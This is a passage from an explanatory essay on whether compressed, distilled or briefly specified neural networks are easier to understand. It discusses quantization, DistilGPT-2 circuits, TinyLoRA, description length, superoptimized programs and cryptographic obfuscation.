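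Most of the features that didn't survive at six or seven bits were degraded but not lost, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. The survival rate also depends on the threshold. At six bits, 80.1% of Pythia's features would survive with a threshold of 0.8, and 44.4% with a threshold of 0.95. Duan also pruned both models until their perplexity roughly matched that of the six-bit versions, and found that pruning and quantization damaged largely the same features. Frequently active features were again more vulnerable, which gives Borobia and colleagues' finding some independent support.

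A low correlation shows that the original dictionary no longer fits well, but a new dictionary might explain the quantized model just as well as the original explained the full-precision one. Even so, an engineer who explains a full-precision model and then deploys the quantized version can't assume that the explanation still holds, even if perplexity has hardly changed.

### Matching outputs without matching mechanisms

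Distillation produces a new network, so there may be no surviving parts to compare. In the standard method, the teacher's scores z for the possible answers become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T controls how evenly the probability spreads over the answers. If a teacher gives an image scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car", the probabilities at T = 1 are about 88%, 12% and 1%. At T = 4 they are 53%, 32% and 15%, which makes it clearer that the image looks more like a dog than a car. The student computes its own probabilities in the same way, and training reduces the divergence

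Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher) log [pᵢ(teacher) / pᵢ(student)],

averaged over many inputs. This is zero whenever the two sets of probabilities agree. The formula contains no term for anything inside either network, so a student that looks up the multiples of 9 in a stored list does as well as one that adds up digits, provided that their outputs are the same.

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) test whether a student network can stand in for its teacher by changing one underlying property of the input at a time and checking whether both networks ignore the same changes. Two methods that add constraints to training often brought the student closer to the teacher, but neither transferred the teacher's mechanisms perfectly.

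This freedom can be useful if the student is a model that people can read. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree of yes/no decisions to imitate a neural network. At each branching point, the tree multiplies the input by a learned filter and calculates the probability of going right from the result. Each end point, or leaf, has a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree outputs the set from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

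On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network was 99.21% accurate. An eight-level decision tree reached 94.45% when trained on the correct labels alone and 96.76% when also trained on the network's outputs. A reader can follow a single classification through eight filters. In a smaller tree, one filter near the bottom separated 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places where the open ends of a 3 would join to make an 8.

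The whole tree is much longer than any one path through it. Its eight levels require 255 filters, each with a weight for each of the 784 pixels, or about 200,000 weights in total. Frosst and Hinton could raise accuracy slightly by averaging over all the leaves, but then explaining a single classification would involve every filter. The tree is readable because each filter applies directly to the input, and a reader needs only the eight filters on one path to follow a classification.

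The tree also explains its own decisions, not the network's. Frosst and Hinton say it imitates the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". Even the outputs don't fully match. The tree was wrong on 3.24% of the test images and the network on 0.79%, so they must have disagreed on at least 2.45%. On a set of printed letters, the accuracy gap was much wider, with the tree at 81.0% and the networks it was trained to imitate at 95.9%.

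Later researchers have distilled networks into other kinds of readable models. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes ELUDE, which imitates a classifier with a weighted sum of labelled concepts. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm that uses a network's activations to turn it into a decision tree. The algorithm assumes that the activations already represent the tree's intermediate steps in a simple form, and it is faster than methods that use only examples or the network's outputs.

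### What DistilGPT-2 keeps from GPT-2

In ordinary distillation, the student is a smaller network of the same kind as its teacher. DistilGPT-2 has six layers and 82 million weights, while its teacher, GPT-2, has twelve layers and 124 million. Each layer in both networks has twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones.

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 continue a series of numbers scattered among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured performance by dividing the probability a model assigned to the correct next number by the probability it assigned to the last number in the series, then taking the logarithm. GPT-2 scored 6.12, which means it assigned the correct number about 450 times the probability, and DistilGPT-2 scored 3.75, or about 43 times. To find the circuit for this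 task, they disabled one part of the model at a time by replacing its activations with averages from scrambled examples, and kept every part whose loss lowered the score by at least 20%.

The student's circuit had noticeably fewer parts. Both models had heads that detect the numbers, carry them to the end of the text and find the next one. The student had no counterpart to a teacher head that detects repeated items, and one of its layers did work that the teacher split between two. The student also had fewer backups. Disabling one of the three shared heads reduced its score by 73 to 88%, compared with 33 to 42% for the teacher. Haskins and Adams found a similar reliance on fewer parts in two other pairs of models, one of which had a teacher with eight billion weights.

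This is the best evidence that distillation can leave less to understand. A smaller circuit is easier to draw, and without backup parts the effect of removing a part is easier to see. But the part that combines two jobs may be harder to describe than either of the original parts, and the diagram applies only to the student, which is worse at the task than the teacher.

A student can lose much of its teacher's ability on a task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested both models on another task, using 1,000 prompts that break off just before a name. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. A model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than chance. They suggest that the student may simply favour the name that appears twice, though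 they didn't test this.

In GPT-2, "name mover" heads in the last three layers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head in DistilGPT-2 that does this. Haskins and Adams had reported a loose match based on similar attention patterns. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found similar patterns, but none of the heads they matched attended more to the right name than to the wrong one. Since the distilled model fails at the task in both studies, similar attention patterns seem too weak a reason to say that the mechanism survived.

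A second mechanism survived distillation much better. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. On prompts like this, GPT-2 gave such numbers a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750. The key attention head for comparing the years in GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9, has almost the same attention patterns as head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation preserves a circuit if its essential steps fit into the student's fewer layers, but acknowledge that two circuits in one pair of models can't establish this.

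The student may have inherited this head instead of learning it from the teacher's outputs, because DistilGPT-2 began training with weights copied from every other layer of GPT-2. Haskins and Adams matched the same two heads in the number-series task. Their other two matches for that task also paired heads with the same number, head 4 with head 4 and head 11 with head 11. With twelve heads in each layer, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the heads were copied, their similarity is little evidence of what training a student to match its teacher's outputs can preserve.

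Perplexity did not indicate which ability had disappeared. DistilGPT-2's perplexity was about 50% higher than GPT-2's on both text datasets that Faumi and Sumanathilaka used, but the model still wrote fluently.

Circuit distillation tries to transfer a chosen mechanism deliberately. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, pair attention heads in the teacher and student whose removal has a similar effect on the task. They then train the student with the combined loss

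L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA),

where the sum runs over the pairs of heads and λ sets its weight. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures whether two heads treat the same inputs as similar to one another. It equals 1 when their patterns of similarity agree completely, so the added term penalises a student whose heads represent the inputs differently from the teacher's.

The team used an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 as the teacher and a three-billion-weight version as the student. In one task, the models had to remember which object was in which box. The teacher was 85% accurate, and the student started at 72%. Ordinary distillation raised the student to 78% and circuit distillation to 82%. When the team paired the heads at random, accuracy fell to 63%, so the choice of pairs mattered. On questions about what characters in a story believe, circuit distillation beat ordinary distillation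 by only two percentage points, 65% to 63%.

Circuit distillation requires access to the teacher's weights, a student that can already do the task to some extent, and a circuit that someone has identified. It can therefore transfer an existing explanation to a smaller model, but it doesn't explain a teacher that nobody understands.

### Do students score higher on interpretability?

Some studies report that distillation does make networks more interpretable. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, used network dissection, as Frankle and Bau did, and found that distillation increased the number of concept detectors. They attribute this to the information about similar classes in the teacher's outputs. When a teacher assigns a picture of a cat a 12% probability of "dog" and 1% of "car", the student can learn that cats and dogs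 have something in common, which it couldn't learn from the label "cat" alone. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) also reports that students learn more visual concepts than networks trained on the raw data.

The 2020 paper compares each student with a network of the same design trained without a teacher. This is a good way to measure what the teacher contributes, but both networks are equally small, so the result can't show that making a network smaller makes it clearer. Han and colleagues also explain the result by what the student learns from, not by its size. If they are right, a student as large as its teacher should benefit too.

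The improvement also doesn't appear on every measure. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled ResNet-152 into the much smaller ResNet-34, using five combinations of temperature and weight on the teacher's outputs. Like Cassano and colleagues, they scored attribution maps against the objects in the images. In all five cases, the fine detail of the student's maps matched the objects less well than the maps of a ResNet-34 trained without a teacher. They conclude that distillation transfers the general area a network relies on more easily than it transfers the exact pixels. A student may therefore gain units that respond to recognisable concepts while its individual decisions become harder to trace to particular parts of an image.

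## How can a few numbers specify a network and say nothing about it?

Researchers can specify an image classifier with 750 numbers, and they can turn one language model into a better one with 13. A person could memorise those 13 numbers in a few minutes and still have no idea what they do. So length may not be the only reason a pruned or distilled network, which still has thousands or billions of weights, is hard to understand.

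### Training in a random subspace

In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many numbers training has to get right. Their simplest example has 1,000 adjustable numbers and ten conditions: the first 100 numbers must add up to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on. Changing one number does no harm if another in its group makes up for it, so only the ten sums have to be right. They call the number of things that have to be right, here ten, the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

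Nobody can calculate the intrinsic dimension of a real network this way, so they estimated it by experiment. They drew random starting weights, θ₀, and froze them. They then drew a random matrix P, with a row for every weight and a column for every number they meant to train, and froze that too. Training could change only a short list of numbers, d, which started as all zeros. At every moment the network's weights were

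θ = θ₀ + P d.

They repeated this with longer and longer lists until the network reached 90% of the performance of one trained in the usual way.

Suppose a network has four weights, which start at 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and d has two entries. The columns of P are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). If training arrives at d = (0.4, −0.2), then P d is (0.1, −0.3, 0.3, 0.1), and the final weights are 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.4.

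One of the networks in the study recognises handwritten digits and has 199,210 weights. It reached the 90% mark when d had about 750 entries. Storing it requires only those 750 numbers and two random seeds, short numbers from which a computer can regenerate θ₀ and P. This takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 for the full list of weights. Decoding requires a lot of computation, since P alone has 149 million entries. The restored network has all 199,210 weights and runs no faster than before.

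No entry of d has a meaning by itself, because each one changes every weight in the network by a random amount. In the digit network, raising one entry by 1 moves a typical weight up or down by about 0.002. The entries also depend on an arbitrary choice of matrix. In the four-weight example, a matrix with columns (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0, −0.71, 0.71, 0) gives the same final weights, apart from rounding, when d is (0.14, 0.42). So 0.4 and −0.2 describe the network only together with one particular P. When Li and colleagues drew new random matrices for the digit task, the trained networks performed about equally well.

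An ordinary weight belongs to one connection between two units. This remains true after pruning, which Li and colleagues describe as a special case of their method in which the trained directions line up with individual weights. A reader of a pruned network can therefore ask what a surviving connection does, but cannot ask the same about an entry of d, because it does not belong to any one connection.

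The decoder in this experiment contains almost no information about digits, because θ₀ and P are random. It contains a little more when the network is convolutional, because that design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. A convolutional network needed only 290 numbers for the same task. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, which made the assumption false, it needed 1,400, while the ordinary network still needed 750. The convolutional network's description was shorter on the original images because its design already contained some of the information.

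### A 26-byte change to a language model

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shortened the list much further by starting from a trained language model instead of random weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, is a variant of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W of the model as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Even in its smallest form, LoRA trains about three million numbers in an eight-billion-weight model. TinyLoRA instead uses

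W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W itself and contain its strongest output directions, their strengths, and the matching input directions. Morris and colleagues kept only the top two directions of each matrix in their main experiments. P₁ to Pᵤ are small random matrices that stay fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, which reduces the total number of trained values in the whole model to 13, or even one.

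Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. After this training on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model answered 91% of the test problems correctly.

It is less clear how much of this accuracy the 26 bytes contributed. The paper's text gives the accuracy before training as 76%, which would make the gain 15 percentage points. But one of its tables lists 88.2% for the same model before training, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems. The table's starting figures come from another team's evaluation, so the test conditions may differ. The harder tests in the table leave more room for improvement. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained. On these figures, training 13 numbers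 achieved about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

The training method made a large difference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a given solution word by word. Reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 numbers and 95% with 120, while supervised training reached 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the two methods provide different information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so four answers to a problem supply at most four bits, all of them relevant. A written solution contains far more bits, many of them about wording that doesn't affect the answer, and supervised training pushes the model to store them all.

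The 26 bytes describe a change to the model, not the model. Information theorists express this with conditional complexity, K(x | y), which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. Here x is the improved model and y is the original, which takes about 15 gigabytes. Someone without the original would need both:

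L(improved model) ≤ L(original) + L(change | original) ≈ 15 gigabytes + 26 bytes.

Leaving out the first term can make anything look simple. For example, if the original model is already given, "change nothing" describes it completely in almost no bits but doesn't explain it.

Morris and colleagues suspect that the original model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer answers. Several results fit this. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, whose earlier training may have included similar problems. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 examples of written-out reasoning substantially improved a 32-billion-weight model, but smaller versions of the same model gained little or got worse. *Quantifying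 Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement from training all of them. If randomly chosen weights work this well, there is little reason to think that any particular one holds the new skill.

Morris and colleagues ran all their experiments on mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to how high a robot holds an object while carrying it, which is more clearly a matter of style.

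A longer update can be easier to interpret. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with rank-1 LoRA, the smallest form of ordinary LoRA, using up to about ten million numbers. This recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from full training on three reasoning tests. Rank-1 LoRA adds one component to each of the 448 adapted matrices, and a component's activation at each word is a single number, so the team could look up the passages in which each component was most active. One responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics.

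They learned this by watching the components as the model processed text, not by reading the ten million numbers. A language model wrote the interpretations and judged only 22% of the components to have one clear meaning, compared with 62% of the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the 448 activations. When Ward and colleagues strengthened individual components to see whether the model's output changed as expected, the results were inconclusive. Their labels may help a reader predict when a component will be active, but no test has yet shown that they predict what happens when someone changes it.

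### What the length reveals

The numbers themselves are unreadable, but it can be useful to know how many a task requires. Li and colleagues gave the digit images random labels, so that a network could only memorise them. A network that had needed about 750 numbers for the real labels now needed 190,000, or 3.8 for each of the 50,000 images. A reader could tell from these two counts alone which network had found a regularity and which had memorised the labels, but not what the regularity was.

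The length of an update can also guarantee something about a model's accuracy on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a theorem of this kind. If an update takes C bits and a team trains it on m problems, then with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

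This leaves out a small correction for the randomness in the model's answers. The formula works because there are only 2^C different updates of C bits. The fewer candidates there are, the less likely it is that one of them does well on the training problems by luck.

For a 26-byte update, C is 208. With 7,500 training problems and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts about 10 percentage points. If C were the length of the whole 15-gigabyte model, the formula would subtract far more than 100 points, leaving no guarantee. Zhu and colleagues used small TinyLoRA updates to a four-billion-weight model to obtain guarantees in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11% of the updated model's actual accuracy.

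The guarantee applies only to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. It also requires that the original model didn't depend on the training problems, so it would not hold for a Qwen model whose earlier training had included them. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the update does inside the network, so a model that reasons soundly and one that relies on a shortcut get the same guarantee if their updates are equally long and they score equally well.

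A short update may also mean that the model could already nearly do the task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this matters for safety, because people with little data or computing power could then bring out a dangerous ability. Their measure counts the bits needed to encode the training answers while the model is still learning, then subtracts the bits the final model would need for the same number of new answers. The difference estimates how much useful information the model absorbed. According to *Bits That Count*, when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can sometimes bring it much of the way to its best performance.

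### The training recipe as a description

Anyone with the training code, the data and the random seed can, in principle, rerun the training and get the same weights. This recipe completely describes the network and can be shorter than any compressed weight file. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have 60,000 images of handwritten digits, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and she may use a neural network.

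| What Alice sends | Bits | Network's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| The labels, without a network | 199,000 | – |
| Every weight at 32 bits | more than 8.6 million | 98.4% |
| Compressed weights | more than 400,000 | 98.4% |
| Numbers for a random subspace | more than 9,280 | 90% |
| Labels encoded during training | 4,100 | 99.5% |

The three figures marked "more than" leave out the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. In the shortest method, called prequential coding, Alice sends the first few labels without any help from the network. She and Bob then train identical networks on those labels, and she uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch. The higher the probability the network assigns to a label, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. They train again on the larger set and continue until Bob has every label. Bob also ends up with the trained network,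 although Alice never sends him any weights. The 4,100 bits record how far the labels differed from the predictions of a network that was still learning, so they contain nothing about how the finished network recognises a 3.

The recipe is short here because Bob already has the images. For a language model, the training text can take up far more space than the weights. *Requential Coding* (2026) avoids having to include that text by having the network generate its own training examples. A stronger model selects which examples the network trains on, and the file records only these selections. The file's length doesn't depend on the number of weights or on how unpredictable the original data were. But a human reading the file would see a long list of choices among machine-generated texts.

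Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which learned to play chess better than any person without using human data. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are easy to describe, so a short program can generate AlphaZero's weights. The weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, even though they take up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues argue that this measure misses what AlphaZero learned, because nobody with limited computing power can get from the algorithm to the weights without thousands of hours of processing. A chess player can't find out which openings AlphaZero plays most often by reading the algorithm.

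Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless think that people can understand the recipe. Researchers teach the code to students, who can then adapt it to other problems. They argue that people can't understand the trained weights in this way because the tasks themselves have no short solution. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, despite many attempts to write instructional books. Any small set leaves out many other rules that matter, so a network that plays Go well has to be complicated too.

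Lillicrap and Kording make the same argument about recognising objects. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a person or a network has to learn and store each of them, along with similar facts about thousands of other things. Lillicrap and Kording regard compactness as necessary for understanding, so they conclude that a network that has learned so many facts may never be compact enough to understand. They note that compression methods could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 weights. They recommend that neuroscientists, who face the same difficulty with brains, study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

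The recipe does explain how networks of this kind arise. Someone who understands it can adapt it to a new task, and can predict that training on random labels will produce a network that fails on new images. But they can't tell whether a particular network will call a blurred photograph a cat unless they run the training and then the network. They also can't tell what disabling one of its units would do. Changing only the random seed in the recipe would produce a network with different weights, and a reader couldn't tell from the two recipes how the networks differed.

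Lillicrap and Kording's argument also doesn't rule out a short account of how a trained network works. A telephone directory can't be summarised in a few principles, but anyone can learn how to look up a number in it. Similarly, a network may store a great many facts but use a fairly simple procedure to find and combine them. Lillicrap and Kording consider a similar case in physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking each atom. They reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. This is a good reason to doubt that a few averages could describe a network, but a short account of the network's procedure wouldn't rely on averages.

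In 2019, they wrote that nobody familiar with the interpretability methods of the time would say that these gave a good understanding of GPT-2. Researchers have since traced how GPT-2 performs some tasks, such as copying the right name to the end of a sentence, though the model as a whole remains poorly understood. The copying mechanism has a short description, even though the list of names GPT-2 has learned does not.

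## Is the shortest program the easiest to understand?

The numbers that specify a network in a random subspace are hard for people to read. Ordinary computer programs are a fairer test of whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand, because people read and write programs every day. For very small programs, a computer can find the shortest one that does a given job.

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) presented a tool that searches for the shortest program that computes the same function as a given one. Its input is a short machine-language program, a list of the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. The tool generates every possible program of one instruction, then of two, and so on, and stops at the first one that matches the input's function. To save time, it runs each candidate on a few chosen numbers, and nearly all the wrong ones fail immediately. It could therefore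 test 50,000 programs per second and find programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours on a computer of the time. Passing a few tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, so Massalin also checked the results by hand and had not yet found a wrong one.

### The sign of a number in four instructions

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Programmers usually write it by testing whether the number is above zero, then whether it is below zero. A compiler translated this code into nine machine instructions for the Motorola 68020 processor. Massalin estimates that most programmers writing the instructions by hand would use eight, and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no conditional jumps, which are instructions that send the processor to a different part of the program depending on the result of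 a test.

The short version uses two registers, d0 and d1, which each hold one number. It also uses the carry flag, a bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition overflows the register or a subtraction borrows. The input x starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1, whose starting value doesn't matter.

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add d0 to itself | d0 = −10, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = 10, carry = 0 |
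| Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1, carry = 1 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 |
| Replace d0 with 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 9, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = −10, carry = 1 |
| Add d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The processor stores every negative number with a 1 as its leftmost bit. Doubling x moves this bit out of the register and into the carry flag, so the carry is 1 only if x is negative. The next instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, which leaves −1 in d1 if x is negative and 0 if it isn't. The instruction after that subtracts from zero. Subtracting anything but zero from zero requires a borrow, so the carry becomes 1 unless x was zero. No later instruction uses the number left in d0. The last instruction then calculates −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for a negative input, 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 for zero, and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive input.

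The program takes up eight bytes, while Massalin's explanation of it runs to more than 100 words and still leaves out a case, the most negative number that fits in the register (−2,147,483,648). Doubling that number leaves 0 in d0, just as doubling zero does. The program still gives the right answer, but only because the second instruction leaves the carry at 1 and the third subtracts the carry as well. A reader therefore can't fully understand the third instruction without knowing a side effect of the second.

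The usual version is also easier to change. To make the function return 2 for positive numbers, a programmer only has to replace the 1 in the first case. The short version has no instruction that contains this 1, because all four instructions together produce the answer for a positive number. To predict the effect of changing one instruction, a programmer has to trace the whole program again for each kind of input.

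### Tricks that readers can learn

Massalin considered the programs less interesting than what they showed about how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together. One of the recurring tricks is to subtract a register from itself along with the carry, which turns a yes/no flag into −1 or 0. The superoptimizer used it to compute the sign function, the absolute value and, in four instructions, the smaller of two numbers.

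Suppose the two numbers are 3 and 8. The program for the smaller number subtracts 8 from 3, which leaves −5 and sets the carry to 1. The trick turns this carry into −1, which the processor stores as a row of 1s. The program then keeps each bit of −5 that lines up with a 1, which is all of them, and adds 8 to get 3. If the numbers are 8 and 3, the subtraction gives 5 with no carry, so the trick produces a row of 0s. These erase the 5, and adding 3 gives 3. A reader who already knows the trick can treat it as a cognitive chunk, a group of items that a person holds in mind as one unit.

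Other short programs become clear once someone supplies the right piece of algebra. One format for decimal numbers gives each digit its own four bits, so it stores 47 as a 4 followed by a 7, which the processor reads as 4 × 16 + 7 = 71. The obvious way to recover 47 is to extract the 4, multiply it by 10 and add the 7. The superoptimizer's six-instruction program instead isolates the 64, divides it by 8 and subtracts the result three times, giving 71 − 24 = 47. If H is the first digit and L the second, it calculates

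(16H + L) − 6H = 10H + L.

This line explains the program but does not appear in it. A reader who knows the line can also follow the first six instructions of an 18-instruction program that converts eight digits, because they apply the same method to four pairs of digits at once.

After learning a few such idioms, a reader needs fewer words to describe each new program. But the superoptimizer takes the first working program of the smallest length, whether or not it is built from idioms that someone knows or that recur. Massalin found it most useful for shortening small sections of a program while keeping the overall logical flow, which makes the program maintainable.

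### The smallest circuit for a function

The superoptimizer compares programs only by their length and outputs, so the organisation of the original program does not affect what it finds. Cryptographers have studied this loss of information closely because they want to publish programs that people can run but not understand. A tool that rewrites programs for this purpose is called an obfuscator.

According to Goldwasser and Rothblum's *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007), Barak and six colleagues began the theoretical study of obfuscation in 2001. They proved that one goal, a program that reveals nothing beyond its outputs, is impossible for some functions. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

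The theory is about logic circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. These differ from the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks. One simple but extremely slow method of obfuscating a logic circuit finds the smallest circuits that compute the same function, writes each out as text and chooses the one that comes first alphabetically. The method therefore turns any two circuits with the same function into exactly the same circuit.

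For example, suppose two engineers each design a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. One engineer thinks of this as "A without B, or B without A" and uses five gates:

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

The other thinks of it as "at least one, but not both" and uses four:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B).

Four gates is the minimum, so the procedure replaces both designs with the same four-gate circuit. This circuit is easy enough to read, but a reader can't tell which design it replaced.

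With a neural network, the design that disappears may be what a researcher wants to know. Two networks might both recognise multiples of 9 below 1,000, one by adding up digits and the other by consulting a stored list. If someone wrote both as logic circuits and minimised them, the results would be identical, and the smallest circuit might use neither method. It could, for instance, split the binary number into groups of three bits and alternately add and subtract them, which works because 8 is one less than 9. In octal notation, where each digit stands for three bits, 738 is 1342, and 2 − 4 + 3 − 1 = 0, so 738 is a multiple of 9. This circuit would correctly describe the function but not how either network computes it.

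Long descriptions can lose this information too. Broadbent and Kazmi (2020) note in *Constructions for Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that any canonical form, a rule that assigns one standard version to each function, is an indistinguishability obfuscator. A complete table of inputs and outputs is a canonical form, and it is usually enormous. The mechanism disappears because the choice of description depends only on the function, as it also does when someone chooses the shortest description with the same outputs. A researcher could avoid the problem by considering only descriptions whose intermediate steps match the network's own, but then this restriction keeps the mechanism in the explanation, rather than the search for brevity.

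### How much does the best obfuscation hide?

Indistinguishability guarantees that the original design is hidden, but not that the obfuscated program is hard to understand. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that, for some functions, revealing a small circuit gives away a great deal. They therefore define best-possible obfuscation, under which the obfuscated program may reveal a lot, but anything someone can quickly work out from it must also be quick to work out from any other program of similar size that computes the same function.

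In symbols, O is the obfuscator, and C₁ and C₂ are two circuits of the same size that compute the same function. For every fast procedure L that tries to learn something from O(C₁), there must be a fast procedure S, called the simulator, such that

L(O(C₁)) ≈ S(C₂),

where ≈ means that no fast test can tell the two results apart. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

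Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that the two kinds of obfuscation are equivalent when the obfuscator is fast. If O is a fast indistinguishability obfuscator, the simulator can compute O(C₂) and run L on it. Since O(C₁) and O(C₂) look alike, L's outputs on them do too.

This proof doesn't cover the smallest-circuit method, because the simulator would have to find the smallest circuit quickly. Alagic, Jeffery and Jordan (2012), in *Partial-indistinguishability obfuscation using braids*, explain why that is unlikely to be possible. Anyone who could do it could also check quickly whether two circuits compute the same function, by minimising both and comparing the results. No fast method can do that for all circuits unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but Goldwasser and Rothblum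 show that if it were true, the smallest circuit would be a best-possible obfuscation.

Fast obfuscators don't rely on making programs short. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation Are NP-Hard* (Nevin, 2026) reports that Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to obfuscate logic circuits efficiently under well-founded assumptions. The definition allows the obfuscated circuit to be much larger than the original, as long as its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the original's. So a program can be hard to understand whether it is as short as possible or much longer than necessary.

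Sometimes the smallest version of a program is also the clearest. Goldwasser and Rothblum discuss ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the bits of an input in a fixed order and end in yes or no. Each function has a unique smallest diagram, which a computer can find quickly from any diagram of manageable size for that function. For example, if a function returns yes only for the password 1011, its smallest diagram checks whether the first bit is 1, the second 0, the third 1 and the fourth 1, and returns no at the first mismatch, so anyone can read off the password. Producing this diagram counts as best-possible obfuscation among such flowcharts, because the password can be found just as easily from any other flowchart for the function.

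The cryptographic argument therefore shows that we can't learn which mechanism a particular network uses from the shortest program with the same outputs, however readable that program may be. It doesn't show that the shortest program is always unreadable.

### Short descriptions that take too long to use

The sign program is hard to understand even though it runs in only four steps. Other short programs are of little use to a person because they take so long to run. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time.

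In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett proposes a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce an object from a very short description. A long string of zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. The second million digits of π may be deep. A short program can produce them, but it has to calculate π to two million digits and throw away the first million. Nobody has proved that every short program for these digits is slow.

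Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a more exact definition. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. A program that stores and prints the million digits of π is fast but about 3.3 million bits long, while a slower program that computes them needs only a tiny fraction of those bits.

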